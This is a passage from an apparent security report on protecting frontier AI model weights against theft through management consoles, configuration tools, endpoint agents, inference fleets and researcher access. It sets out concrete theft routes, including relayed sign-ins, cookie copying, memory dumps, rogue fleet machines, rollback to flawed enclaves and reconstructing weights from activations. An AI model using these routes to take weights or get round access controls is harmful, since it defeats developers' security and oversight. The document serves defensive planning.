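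A developer can reduce the problem by separating code that changes slowly from code that changes hourly. The programs that decrypt checkpoints, divide a model among chips and save it again probably change rarely enough for full review. Researchers can often test new ideas on small models whose theft would matter little. Thiergart and colleagues go furthest in separating the two. They ban interactive coding beside the weights but let AI models write and run experiments without full human review on confined machines elsewhere on an isolated network.

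Some experiments need the full model, though, including studies of its internal workings and tests of new methods for training it further. If researchers run unreviewed code in the same process as the weights, a signed image gives little protection, because their code can read everything the signed program can. Like a pipeline administrator, they can reach the weights through code they control, but without the delay. The developer must either treat them as administrators or change how they work with the model.

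## Device management, configuration tools and endpoint security consoles

An intruder who can run programs on the laptop of someone with access doesn't need to change a job's code or break into a node. Most companies own several systems that would let an intruder run programs this way. IT and security staff use the central consoles of these systems to install software, change settings and run commands on thousands of machines. The commands usually run as root, or as SYSTEM, the Windows account with similar power, so an administrator of a console can do almost anything on every machine it manages.

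### Device management for laptops

Companies commonly manage laptops with Microsoft's Intune, a cloud service, or with Jamf if the laptops are Apple's. Many also still run Configuration Manager, an older Microsoft product that they host themselves and often use for Windows servers too.

An Intune administrator can take over a cluster administrator's session with the same kind of cookie-copying script that Wavestone's attacker ran on a Global Administrator's workstation. If the company ties each session to one device, a copied cookie won't work elsewhere, but the script can still send commands from the cluster administrator's own machine. Her hardware key doesn't help because she has already signed in with it. On a researcher's laptop, the same script would give the Intune administrator any weights the researcher can load or copy.

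He could also propose a code release from one pipeline administrator's laptop and approve it from another's. This would defeat the two-person rule that removed most pipeline administrators from the invented developer's top tier. A hardware key that someone has to touch for every approval makes this harder, but a program on the laptop could wait until the administrator makes a genuine approval and change what she is approving.

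An intruder may be able to take over the console without an administrator's account. Misconfiguration Manager, a public catalogue maintained by SpecterOps researchers, describes several attacks on Configuration Manager that give an intruder control of the management server and every machine it manages. In one, an intruder with an ordinary account makes the management server sign in to a machine he controls, then relays that sign-in to the server's database and makes himself a full administrator. The attack depends on settings that a company can change, but a ten-year-old installation may still have the old ones.

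### Configuration tools for servers

Administrators use a configuration tool to describe how their servers should be set up, and the tool changes each server to match. If the tool manages the nodes that load weights, its administrators have root on those nodes and don't need access to anyone's laptop to reach the weights.

Ansible, Puppet and Salt are widely used configuration tools that deliver commands in different ways. Ansible logs in to each server from a control machine, so an intruder who copies that machine's login keys can log in to the servers without Ansible. Puppet runs a program on each server that fetches new instructions every half hour by default, so a malicious change could reach a whole cluster within about 30 minutes. Salt's central server, called the master, can send a command to every machine at once.

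In 2020, attackers exploited a flaw in Salt that let anyone who could connect to a master run commands as root on the machines it managed. They installed cryptocurrency mining software on the servers of Ghost, a publishing platform. DigiCert, which issues digital certificates, took a public log server out of service because the intruders could have reached its signing key.

Some people can control these tools without having accounts on them. Teams usually keep the tools' instructions in a code repository, so anyone who can merge a change there can become root on the nodes. A developer can require two people to review those changes, as it does for its build pipeline. But Ansible and Salt also let an administrator run a command on every node without touching the repository, so the review rule gives little protection until the developer blocks such commands on the nodes that hold weights.

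### Endpoint detection and remote response

Endpoint detection software records what programs do on each machine and alerts security analysts to suspicious activity. Many products also let an analyst open a command line on the machine to collect files or stop an intruder. A company often installs the same product on its laptops and servers, so one analyst's account may reach both a cluster administrator's workstation and the nodes she manages. Wavestone counts the most powerful of these accounts in the top tier because of this reach.

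Some analysts work for outside companies that monitor many customers' machines overnight. A state could recruit one of these analysts without approaching the developer's own staff.

The maker of the software can also reach every machine through its updates. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its Windows customers a faulty data file that crashed their computers. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices failed, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff had to repair many computers by hand because they could no longer start normally. Some customers had chosen to delay new versions of the software, but that setting didn't cover such data files. The failure was an accident and gave nobody access, but an attacker able to send a program through the same channel would have reached the same machines.

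### Below the top tier or in it

Microsoft's scheme puts enterprise-wide IT management in the management plane, one layer below the access control plane. Under the rule of indirect control, any console that manages a tier-zero administrator's workstation belongs in tier zero.

Microsoft's guidance partly supports the stricter view. Microsoft acknowledges that an attacker who takes over the management plane can often gain control of the workload layer, where Microsoft places models. In its guide to privileged access, it also warns that a single compromised workstation or management interface can open a path to the whole company. It tells companies to build their locked-down administrator workstations with Intune and Defender for Endpoint, Microsoft's endpoint detection product. Whoever controls those two products can therefore weaken the machines that protect the top layer.

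Petri's *Why Microsoft Intune Belongs in the Tier 0 Identity Control Plane* adds that Intune helps determine who may sign in. Intune checks whether each device meets the company's security rules, and Entra can use the result to allow or block the user's sign-in. An attacker who controlled the rules could mark safe laptops as unsafe and lock out the staff who would respond to the attack. He could probably also loosen the rules so that an unsafe device passed. Intune's role in sign-in is a reason to include it even under the narrow view, which covers any system that determines access.

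Microsoft's placement is easier to defend for ordinary IT work. Device-management staff spend much of their time installing office software and replacing lost phones, and tier-zero controls would slow all of this work. If their console manages only the sales department's laptops, those controls would protect very little. Each console should be in the same tier as the highest-tier machine it manages.

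| Machines the console manages | What its administrators can gain | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Laptops of sales and finance staff | Those employees' email and files | Management plane |
| Laptops of researchers who use constrained interfaces | The researchers' sessions, but no full copy of the weights | Management plane, with close monitoring |
| Laptops of researchers who can copy weights | The weights | Top tier |
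| Workstations of top-tier administrators | Those administrators' rights | Top tier |
| Nodes that load weights | Root, and with it the weights in memory | Top tier |

### Stryker and other attacks through management consoles

On March 11, 2026, hackers wiped a large number of computers and phones at Stryker, a US medical technology company. KrebsOnSecurity (2026) reported, citing an unnamed source, that the hackers appeared to have used Intune's remote wipe command. The attack disrupted orders, manufacturing and shipping. According to MassDevice, Stryker told investors on April 9 that its factories were fully operational again but the attack had materially affected its first-quarter results.

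A group calling itself Handala, which unconfirmed reports link to Iran's intelligence ministry, claimed responsibility for the attack. It said it had wiped more than 200,000 systems and taken 50 terabytes of data. TechRadar's *Stryker hackers allegedly wiped tens of thousands of devices* relays a lower figure from the news site BleepingComputer, whose source said almost 80,000 devices were wiped within a few hours. Investigators found no evidence that the hackers had taken any data.

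According to that source, the hackers took over an Intune administrator's account and used it to create a new Global Administrator. The Intune role doesn't by itself allow this, so either the account had other rights or the hackers took another step, perhaps by running a script on a more powerful administrator's machine. They wouldn't have needed the new account to wipe devices. Stryker's *Form 8-K* (2026), a filing with US regulators, describes effects on the company's Entra directory, servers and workstations but doesn't mention Intune, so it doesn't settle how the hackers carried out the attack. It also corrects Stryker's early statements that there was no malware, because investigators later found a malicious file that the hackers had used to run commands and hide their activity.

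The Stryker attack is good evidence of how many machines one console can reach, but the hackers destroyed data and apparently didn't steal any. Attacks on other management tools show how an intruder can use such tools to gain and keep access. Help Net Security's *Attackers exploit N-able N-central flaw to reach managed endpoints (CVE-2026-18577)* (2026) describes intruders taking over an administrator's account on N-central, a product that IT contractors use to manage their customers' computers. The intruders opened remote sessions on those computers and set up a hidden connection that kept working after they lost access to the N-central server. The security company Huntress found that the flaw let an attacker control domain controllers, the servers that run a company's directory.

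In November 2026, an attacker used ScreenConnect, a remote support tool, to install software on at least 288 machines at 48 organizations. He reached about a third of them in the first ten minutes. Splashtop's *SCKit ScreenConnect attacks* reports that Huntress traced the attacker's commands to an add-on that accepted a blank access key if the administrator had never set one. The commands didn't pass through ScreenConnect's user accounts or second sign-in factor, so strict rules for human administrators wouldn't have stopped them. Splashtop sells a competing product, but the figures come from Huntress.

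States use these tools as well. In May 2025 ConnectWise, which makes ScreenConnect, disclosed an intrusion that affected a small number of ScreenConnect customers. It believed a state was responsible. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes a later compromise involving ConnectWise to a group it calls Storm-0940, which used AI agents to work faster and misused applications' credentials in Microsoft 365.

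It is harder to say how common such attacks are. Help Net Security's *How RMM abuse gives attackers a way in* (2026) reports that attackers used remote management software in 45 percent of the incidents on laptops, servers and similar machines that Huntress recorded in early 2026. That figure includes cases in which attackers installed the software themselves, which doesn't require control of a company's console. Forgotten tools are a related problem. Acronis, which sells remote management software, found at least one additional remote management or access tool on 63.1 percent of the 1.8 million machines running its own, according to Help Net Security's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026). Some of these tools had a legitimate use, while others may have remained after a company changed IT contractors. A developer that secures its official console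 could still have an old remote management tool on a cluster administrator's laptop.

### A separate console for top-tier machines

The most effective remedy is to manage top-tier machines from a separate console. The invented developer had 26 people in its top tier, including five device-management administrators. If it buys a second management system for the other 21 people's workstations and hires two people to run it, the original five can leave the top tier and the two new administrators join it, for a total of 23. The new console should also manage the workstations of the six pipeline administrators outside the top tier, because their approvals can release code. It would then manage 29 workstations, including those of its own two administrators.

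This works only because the developer has already given its researchers constrained interfaces. If all 60 could still copy weights from their laptops, the original console's administrators could use those laptops to copy the weights too, and the five would have to stay in the highest tier.

The two consoles need separate administrator accounts, and neither should be able to install software on the other's server. The developer also has to maintain both, and a console that manages only 29 machines could easily go without updates. When Huntress checked its customers' N-central servers shortly after the August flaw became public, 55.6 percent of those it could reach still lacked the fix.

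Stryker's experience provides some evidence that separation helps. According to Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026), services that the company ran in Amazon's and Google's clouds kept working because their infrastructure was independent of the corporate systems. However, one of them used Entra to sign people in. The hackers might have been able to get in that way if they had tried, so the service's survival is weak evidence that it was safe.

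### Scoped roles and second approvals

A week after the attack on Stryker, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) told organizations to give each device-management role as few permissions as possible, use sign-in methods that resist phishing, and require a second administrator to approve sensitive changes. CISA based this advice on Microsoft's guidance for Intune but said the same principles apply to other products.

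Microsoft (2026) explains how to limit an Intune administrator to particular actions on particular devices, such as those of one region or team. A developer could use this to prevent its help desk from managing researchers' laptops. But the Intune Administrator and Global Administrator roles carry broad permissions, and Microsoft advises against using either for daily Intune work. Scoped roles reduce the number of people who can reach a sensitive machine. A separate console can also keep out the main console's most powerful administrators.

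Intune can require a second approval for wipes, scripts and role changes, including when another program requests them. Health-ISAC's *Best Practices* (2026), advice from a security-sharing group for the health sector, recommends this for every destructive command. To follow this rule, the company needs approvers on duty at all hours and an emergency procedure for when none of them answers. Microsoft recommends reviewing each use of that procedure afterward, but an intruder who used it could have achieved his goal before the review.

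A developer worried about theft needs a stricter rule than one worried about mass device wipes. Requiring a second approval for actions on more than 100 devices might have stopped the wipe at Stryker, but a thief needs to run only one script on one cluster administrator's workstation. Petri's advice to try risky changes on a small group of devices first has the same limitation. On machines that can be used to reach the weights, every script and software installation should need a second person's approval, however few devices it affects. Analysts could still cut a laptop off from the network without waiting for approval, since that doesn't give them access to anything on it.

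### Keeping the security agent without its remote commands

The developer can also switch off remote response on nodes and top-tier workstations. Analysts could then no longer use the security console to open a command line on those machines and reach the weights, but investigations would take longer. To examine a suspicious node, an analyst would have to ask a cluster administrator to collect the evidence, and that administrator might be the person under suspicion. A second cluster administrator should therefore collect it while the analyst watches.

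Some developers may prefer to remove the security agent from the nodes because it runs with such high privileges and takes updates from an outside company. They would then lose the record of what programs do there, including any that read another program's memory. Huntress raised this concern about N-central servers, which often have no detection software because their owners treat them as sealed appliances. Attackers also try to disable detection software. Acronis describes a ransomware group that gives its partners tools to do this, and warns that losing monitoring on a shared management server can leave defenders unable to see several environments at once.

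An agent that reports events but accepts no commands from analysts is better for most nodes. The developer can try every update, including data files like the one that caused the CrowdStrike failure, on a few test nodes first. The agent's maker could still reach the weights, since a malicious update could pass those tests and act later. The reports should go to a store that cluster administrators can't edit. Anyone with root can switch the agent off, so analysts should also get an alert whenever a node stops reporting.

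## Production inference fleets and their operators

A developer usually trains a model on one large cluster and then serves it from many smaller ones, often in several countries. Each group of machines that answers requests needs a complete copy of the finished weights and must load it quickly when traffic rises or a machine fails. Inference operators look after these machines day and night. A stalled fleet wastes money, as a stalled training run does, but it also turns away customers, so an operator called at night will use whatever access she has to fix it.

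### From an approved checkpoint to a running server

Once someone approves a checkpoint for release, a conversion job decrypts it, usually compresses the weights, divides them among the chips that will serve them, and encrypts the result. For models that need SL4 or SL5, *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), Pattern Labs and Anthropic's reference design for protecting models while they run, recommends either destroying any unencrypted copy immediately after conversion or training and converting the model entirely inside protected hardware.

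A distribution service then sends the encrypted files to storage at each site, and from there to caches near the servers. When a server starts, it obtains the key, decrypts the weights and loads them onto its accelerators.

| Stage | Are the weights readable? | Who could take or redirect a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion | Yes, in the job's memory | Anyone who can change the job or has root on its node |
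| Distribution to sites | No | Anyone who can add a destination, though the copy is useless without the key |
| Cache near the servers | Only if the developer keeps them decrypted to save time | Anyone with root on the cache |
| Loading and serving | Yes, in memory | Anyone with root, or who can run a program under the server's identity |
| Crash or debugging | Yes, in any memory dump | Anyone who can trigger a dump or read the place where dumps go |
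| Replacing a machine | Yes, once the new machine has the key | Anyone who can add a machine of their own to the fleet |

Access to memory dumps and the ability to add machines to the fleet are easy to overlook. A memory dump is a file that records what a program had in memory when it failed. On an inference server, that includes weights. Developers often collect dumps in a central store so that many engineers can study them. Adding a machine to the fleet is even more convenient for a thief, because the distribution service then delivers a working model to him.

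### Two ways to classify the operators

Some security teams would put inference operators in the top tier because the copies of the weights they handle are finished and often compressed, so a thief could use them immediately. Operators with root on the servers can reach the weights the same way cluster administrators can during training, and they usually outnumber those administrators. The invented developer has 25 operators and 12 cluster administrators.

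Outages make this access harder to control. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the servers Apple built to handle AI requests from its phones and computers. It notes that administrators of ordinary cloud services can generally use a remote shell (a command line on a distant machine) during a serious outage, and that it is very hard to limit what they do during a session. An administrator rescuing data from a failing server might copy users' data by accident, and a thief with her credentials could do so deliberately. Experts told RAND that even well-defended companies may give a few people in operations or legal departments emergency access to every relevant encryption key. This access particularly concerned RAND because it bypasses so many other defenses.

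The opposing view is that operators have this power only because of how developers set up their servers. An inference server does much the same work all day and stores nothing that exists only there. If it fails, a program can erase it and load the model on another machine. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review of Apple's plans, makes the related point that Apple's promise to keep no user data can hold for inference but probably not for training. If the servers need no repairs by hand, operators can restart and replace them without being able to read their contents. An intruder with an operator's account could then cause an outage but not steal the weights, so operators could move down a tier.

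There is good evidence that a company can run servers this way. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, launched its Nitro servers in 2017, according to Saidi, one of its senior engineers. AWS staff maintain them through a limited set of logged commands, none of which gives access to customers' data. The drawback is that staff can't debug a production machine in place, so they have to reproduce subtle faults elsewhere with the customer's help.

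AWS describes such faults as rare, but they are probably more common in a fleet that gets a new model every few months and new chips every year or two. The developer could reproduce many crashes and slowdowns on a test machine with random numbers in place of the weights. But if the model runs normally and gives slightly wrong answers, engineers may need the real weights to find the cause.

### A server that nobody can log in to

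Apple left remote shells and debugging tools out of its servers' software. Each server runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that machine, and nobody can add code while it is running. Apple also removed general-purpose logging, so only log entries and measurements in a fixed, reviewed form can leave the server. A developer guarding weights needs the same restriction on logging, since a program that can write arbitrary data to a log can write the weights there.

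The software image should contain no secrets, because anyone who obtains it can extract them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend a general loader that receives the encrypted weights separately. The same loader can then serve many models and may rarely need to change, which makes strict review of its code easier to sustain.

Repair has to be automatic. A monitoring program stops sending requests to a faulty server, restarts it, and replaces it if that fails. The key management service must require attestation from the replacement before releasing the key. Otherwise, an operator could still obtain the weights by adding her own machine.

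Operators also need to be able to return to an earlier version when a new one fails. But if an earlier version has a known flaw, an intruder could restore it, use its valid signature to get the key, and then exploit the flaw to read the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this a "bring your own vulnerable enclave" attack (an enclave is the protected area in which the model runs). The developer has to remove a flawed version from the key policy as soon as it discovers the flaw, even if that leaves operators with no earlier version to use.

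Apple allows no emergency access. A developer that wants to allow it could have the server erase its weights and lose its access to the decryption key before a shell opens. Two people would approve each session, and a log that neither can edit would record it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a server can decrypt weights while in debugging mode, someone can probably decrypt them outside the protected area too.

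A few faults will still require an engineer to examine a server with readable weights. At the invented developer, this would be a job for the cluster administrators, who are already in the top tier. If two of the twelve had to be on call at all times, each would be on call for:

168 hours × 2 people ÷ 12 = 28 hours per week

That is manageable if they are rarely called. If they were called every night, the developer would soon give some operators the same access, and its top tier would grow again.

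### Limiting what leaves the fleet

A limit on outgoing data is harder to apply to an inference fleet than to a research cluster, because the fleet's purpose is to send data out. RAND's suggested limit for SL4 allows about 1.6 kilobytes a second for a one-terabyte model. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words and average about four bytes of English text:

1,600 bytes ÷ 4 bytes = 400 tokens per second

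If each user received 50 tokens a second, only eight people could use the model at once. RAND allows a developer to treat each server as a separate protected setup with its own limit, which makes the fleet's total limit much larger. But all the servers hold the same weights, so an intruder who controlled 1,000 of them could copy a different thousandth of the model from each and have all of it in about a week. Copying the model from one server would take 20 years.

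For serving, restricting where data goes and what form it takes is probably more useful. The servers could have no route to the internet and send their answers only to a gateway that passes nothing but text. At SL4, RAND wants such connections to go through simple hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. An intruder who controlled the servers might still disguise weights as answers, so RAND also recommends monitoring for large amounts of output that no human could read.

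### Models on other companies' machines

Developers also serve their models through cloud companies. AWS's *Try the new console experience in Amazon Bedrock* lists the latest GPT and Claude models among those available on Bedrock, AWS's service for running AI models. The cloud company's employees may then have administrative power over machines that hold the weights.

| Arrangement | Who controls the hardware | Who controls orchestration | Who should control the keys |
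|---|---|---|---|
| The developer rents machines from a cloud company | The cloud company | Usually the developer | The developer, outside its account with that company |
| The cloud company offers the model through its own service | The cloud company | The cloud company | The developer, with keys released only to approved software |
| A customer runs the model in its own data center | The customer | The customer | The developer, with keys released only to approved software |

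*OpenPcc* (2026) notes that the host of an ordinary virtual machine can examine the machine's memory and network traffic. According to AWS (2026), however, nobody can log in to its Nitro hosts or read the memory of customers' machines, and its service terms include these restrictions. AWSInsider (2024) reports that AWS names model weights among the data its own staff must be unable to access, and that the protection covers machines with GPUs and Amazon's own AI chips. A developer that rents these machines can also keep its own staff out by using the specially configured images described in AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators*.

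Bedrock differs because AWS also runs the serving software. AWS's *Endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock* states that every model there runs on an engine called Mantle, which AWS designed to give AWS operators no access to customers' data. But the customers are the companies that send prompts, and the weights belong to the developer, so this protection does not necessarily cover the weights. AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle* describes a partial safeguard for them, which requires the services that handle the weights to prove what software they are running.

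Most of this evidence comes from AWS. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that outsiders find it hard to verify such restrictions, although the security firm NCC Group reviewed AWS's claims about Nitro in 2023. Even if the claims are all true, the AWS engineers who can sign new Nitro software still have a path to the weights. They belong in the developer's top tier for the same reason as the chipmaker's firmware signers, and the developer can't supervise them either.

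RAND's rules would exclude much of this hosting. At SL3, no third-party service may have access to the weights, and the machines that hold them may not be shared with other organizations. SL4 requires at least a separate room for the developer's hardware. It is debatable whether a sealed cloud service has "access" in RAND's sense, since its machines have to read the weights even if none of its employees can. RAND's concern is theft, so a service that actually kept its employees out would serve much of the rule's purpose. But a state could still recruit someone at the host who can sign software or reach the hardware.

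### Anthropic's design and Apple's servers

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out to let a developer run its model on a machine whose owner it doesn't trust. The owner starts a protected program and passes it the encrypted weights, but only the program can obtain the decryption key. The developer and the owner can each inspect the program's source code, build it themselves and compare the results, so neither has to trust the other's build system.

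Most of the remaining risk depends on where the key management service runs:

- In the developer's account with the host, it is easiest to set up, but the host or an intruder with administrator rights could change the key policy.
- On the developer's own machines, the host can't change the policy. The developer has to build a secure service and check each server's proof of identity correctly, and a mistake in either could release the key.
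- Inside the protected area, the key never leaves, as RAND recommends at SL4. But some current products have no permanent storage there, so a restart could lose the key.

Another suggestion is to keep the key service offline until a server needs it. This could work for a dangerous model that few people use, but a large public fleet starts servers at all hours, so its key service could rarely be offline.

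The design covers weights only while a model is answering requests. It leaves out training, backups and the security of the links between accelerators. Those links matter because a frontier model runs on many accelerators at once. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), which announced the paper, said the company was still "researching and building" the technology. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a forecast on the forum LessWrong, gave about a 70 percent chance that both OpenAI and Anthropic would launch such systems by mid-2027.

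Apple's system is already in use, but Apple built it to protect users' requests. Apple guarantees that the servers use a request only to answer it, delete it afterward, and never show it to Apple's staff. Outside researchers can inspect the software, and users' devices send data only to servers running that software. Apple describes protecting the models themselves only against tampering, and it does not promise that its staff cannot copy them.

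According to the LessWrong forecast, a thief would have to break the same protections to steal the weights as to read users' requests. That is only partly true of Apple's design. Apple assumes that a skilled attacker with physical access might break into a server and extract the data it is processing, so the design aims to prevent attackers from steering a chosen person's requests to that server. The server would then process only a small share of all requests. This does not protect the weights, because a thief can take the model from any server that holds it, or from one group of servers if the model is split among several.

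Apple has since extended the system to Google's cloud. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes servers there with NVIDIA GPUs, on which Apple still controls all the software. Apple keeps a tamper-evident record of every machine. The identity of the components most useful for stealing user data must be verified through hardware from at least two independent suppliers, so a thief who compromised one supplier would still have to get past another. Apple was introducing these protections gradually during a summer preview, so the system is better evidence that a company can seal servers at another company's site than that the full design works at scale.

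### Whether serving is the weakest point

At SL5, RAND would keep weights on a network with no connection to the outside world "except for production use". A model on such a network can't serve the public. RAND says more research is needed before a developer could serve a model and still meet SL5.

RAND expects each production copy of the weights to sit in a device modeled on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses secret keys without ever releasing them. The device would run the model and allow limited fine-tuning, but its hardware would give it no way to output the weights. RAND considers this approach far more robust than the others it describes, because no person or group could read the weights. But in 2024 it knew of no working example, and it left open how a developer would copy weights to new devices when demand rises. The device also would not stop someone from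 misusing ordinary requests, for example by training an imitation on the model's answers.

Without such devices, a serving fleet that operators can still log in to is probably the developer's weakest point, because it has the most copies of the weights and the most sites, and often depends on outside hosts. At the invented developer, keeping remote shells on the servers would put all 25 operators back in the top tier, raising it from 23 people to 48. Sealing the servers keeps the operators out of that tier, provided that none of them can sign the software, change the key policy or open emergency access on their own. A state attacker that found the fleet sealed would probably turn to the research clusters, where people still need to work with the weights directly.

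## The case for treating researchers as administrators

The hypothetical developer moved its 60 researchers out of the top tier by giving them constrained interfaces. At a developer without such interfaces, researchers load and copy weights in their ordinary work, and anyone who takes over one of their accounts can do the same. Some security teams would therefore hold these researchers to the rules for administrators. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on why the researchers need the weights.

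### What researchers do with a checkpoint

A researcher may resume training from a checkpoint after a crash, or fine-tune it for a new purpose. She may compare checkpoints to find out when the model gained or lost an ability. She may also record the model's activations, the numbers it computes between a prompt and an answer, to study how it works. When training goes wrong, she looks for a numerical fault, such as a value too large for its number format, which can spread through the model and ruin the run within a few steps.

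Thiergart and colleagues say that the systems used for training, fine-tuning, inference and studying a model's internal workings need direct access to the weights. RAND notes that most uses don't require flexible read access to all the weights. These claims are compatible, because the program has to read every weight, while the person who started it usually needs only the results.

| Task | What the researcher has to see | Does she need to read the weights herself? |
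|---|---|---|
| Resuming training | The loss, a measure of the model's errors, and any sudden jumps in it | No, the training program loads the checkpoint |
| Fine-tuning | The loss and the new model's answers | Rarely, unless she is inventing a new way of changing the weights |
| Comparing checkpoints | Test scores, or how much each layer has changed | Rarely, since a program can report one number per layer |
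| Inspecting activations | Activations for prompts she chooses | Sometimes, because some studies trace how one layer's weights affect the next |
| Debugging numerical faults | Usually the largest and smallest values in each layer | Sometimes, when those summaries don't explain the fault |

Debugging is the best argument for full access. Suppose a training run's loss stops being a valid number. A researcher finds the layer where the first invalid value appeared, looks at the values feeding into it, and discovers that the job had loaded one shard from the wrong file. She chooses what to examine next based on what she has just seen, so nobody could have listed the permitted questions in advance. But she might look at only a few thousand numbers out of hundreds of billions, and she has no reason to take a copy away.

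A researcher who records enough of a layer's inputs and outputs can calculate its weights, so sharing activations is less safe than it looks. An intruder who chooses the inputs can similarly copy the weights column by column.

Their software gives many researchers more access than any of these tasks requires. RAND points out that popular programs for debugging and interpretability (the study of how a model works inside) provide full access to the weights. A researcher who only looks at activations may be able to copy the entire model.

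### The same loss from a less protected machine

A researcher who can copy model weights can steal the model just as a cluster administrator can, and the developer can't undo either theft. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) notes that insiders can steal weights without the elaborate intrusion an outsider would need, because they already have legitimate access.

A researcher's machine is also likely to be easier to break into than an administrator's. If she uses her everyday laptop to copy model weights, she has an administrator's power on what Microsoft would class as an ordinary user's machine. In one morning she might open a paper from a stranger, follow a link to his code and install a package published the night before. An identity administrator would not be allowed to do this on her privileged workstation.

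Researchers also outnumber cluster administrators, 60 to 12. At the invented 1 percent yearly risk per account used earlier, the chance of losing at least one account in a year is about 45 percent for the researchers and 11 percent for the administrators. If email and web browsing doubled each researcher's risk, the researchers' figure would rise to about 70 percent.

Microsoft's definitions allow for treating researchers as administrators. *Securing privileged access* covers IT administrators and "other users with access to business critical assets". *Secure your privileged administrative accounts with a phased roadmap* (2018) gives the example of people who manage social media accounts rich in customer data. *Privileged access* always gives the highest protection to IT administrators who can reach most of a company's systems, but says only that other accounts with a high business impact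 may need it.

### What the controls would do to a working day

The biggest change would be a separate account on a separate device. The researcher would read papers and email on her laptop and work with the weights only from a locked-down workstation where she could do neither. When a job failed with an unfamiliar error, she would search for the answer on one machine and type the fix on the other. If new packages had to come through a reviewed mirror, trying one could take days.

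Hardware login keys take less time. RAND's SL2 benchmark requires staff to use the key for every sensitive interaction, or whenever a short period, such as 60 seconds, has passed since they last used it. A hundred touches a day at five seconds each would take about eight minutes, though the interruptions might bother a researcher more than the lost time.

RAND's SL3 benchmark also rules out persistent access, so a researcher's permissions would expire unless she renewed them, like an administrator's temporary rights under Microsoft's *Privileged access management*. Renewal would delay her only briefly if approvers answered within minutes. But if her access expired at midnight and stopped an experiment, she could lose a night's work, so a running job needs its own permission that lasts until it finishes.

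Logging a researcher's sessions takes none of her time, but she may be less willing to try half-formed ideas if an analyst might read them. At Security Level 3 (SL3), RAND recommends that security staff review samples of these sessions and that employees know about the monitoring, because this may deter a thief. The logs could also contain research secrets, so the developer would have to protect them.

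Requiring a second approval for copies would rarely affect the tasks in the table. It would mainly stop researchers from copying a checkpoint to a convenient folder before each experiment. RAND goes further at SL3 and requires security staff to review every sensitive action before it takes effect, which it admits may cause significant delay. That delay would most affect a researcher trying to recover a failed run at night.

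Stricter vetting would occasionally take a few hours, but it could delay a new researcher's start. RAND recommends extensive screening every six months for employees with access to the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, argues that most technology companies' commercial background checks are insufficient, and describes impostors who apply for remote IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated images. It suggests extending government security clearances to researchers in sensitive roles, or borrowing parts of the process, such as checks for ties to foreign intelligence services.

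A separate device, a hardware key and expiring access mainly stop outsiders from using a researcher's account. They do little about a researcher who decides to steal, because she would pass every check. Logging, second approvals and vetting are more useful against her. Colleagues may also notice warning signs. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on cases where an employee was convicted of taking data, and in almost 40 percent of them, people had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. An insider with a state's support is harder to stop. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), even leading developers acknowledge that they can't yet defend against such people.

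### RAND's ceilings and the split among its experts

RAND's SL3 limits allow up to 100 people to run code with restricted output, 50 to work directly on an isolated network, and 20 to make copies. People who only send prompts to the model don't count toward these limits.

All 60 of the invented developer's researchers would fit within the first limit, but the second would exclude ten of them and the third would exclude 40. Other staff also count toward the limits. If the developer's 12 cluster administrators count as people who can make copies, at most eight researchers could keep that ability. The limits don't grow with the company, so a developer with 1,000 researchers would have to stop at least 900 of them from running their own code on its protected models.

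RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should be authorized to access a developer's weights. Some insisted that a developer could not secure its weights without cutting that number aggressively, for example to the low tens. Others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Fourteen of the 32 experts were senior staff at frontier AI companies, who would know how research there works, but RAND does not report which side each of them took.

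The argument for keeping the number of people in the low tens is partly that a security team can watch 20 people far more closely than 100. Microsoft similarly gives fewer people the internal roles that carry more risk. The opposing argument is that a state needs only one recruit and may well find one among 20. If so, limiting what each researcher can take may protect the weights better than removing some researchers. RAND expects constrained interfaces to considerably ease the conflict between security and productivity.

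### Lost speed, workarounds and recruitment

Frontier developers compete on how quickly they can run experiments, so researchers have good reason to object to controls that slow them down. No one appears to have published a measurement of how much time AI researchers lose to these controls. RAND reports only that its experts' estimates varied widely, and that at SL4 and SL5 they disagreed most about measures likely to harm productivity, collaboration and culture.

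The closest evidence comes from August 2026, when OpenAI tightened security in its research environment. OpenAI wrote that this brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" and that many workloads remained paused until it could move them to more secure systems. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, some frontier training stopped for two weeks, and a large training run restarted only on August 28. OpenAI was mainly restricting what its AI models could reach, though it also strengthened protection of model weights. It gave no figure for lost staff time, and its 20 percent estimate for monitoring overhead refers to computing power.

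Microsoft's evidence is less direct. The company needed more than 200 engineers to remove excessive access between Microsoft 365 applications (Microsoft, 2025). This suggests that such controls take a lot of work to build, but it doesn't show how much they slow people down afterward. Microsoft claims that its account controls maintain or improve productivity. That may be true for someone who does the same work on the same laptop every day, but it is less likely for a researcher who has to move between two machines.

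A rough calculation gives some idea of the cost. Suppose the controls took 45 minutes of each researcher's day:

60 researchers × 45 minutes = 45 hours per day

That is nearly six people's full-time work. The 45 minutes is a guess, and a developer could get a better estimate by putting ten researchers under the controls for a month and counting the experiments they finish. The developer should count delays to safety research separately, because people who study a model's internal workings often need the most flexible access. RUSI, a British defense think tank, recommends in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluations. The paper is about outside evaluators, but security can conflict with safety work by a developer's own staff too. In August, OpenAI responded to this conflict by moving safety and alignment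 workloads to its new environments first.

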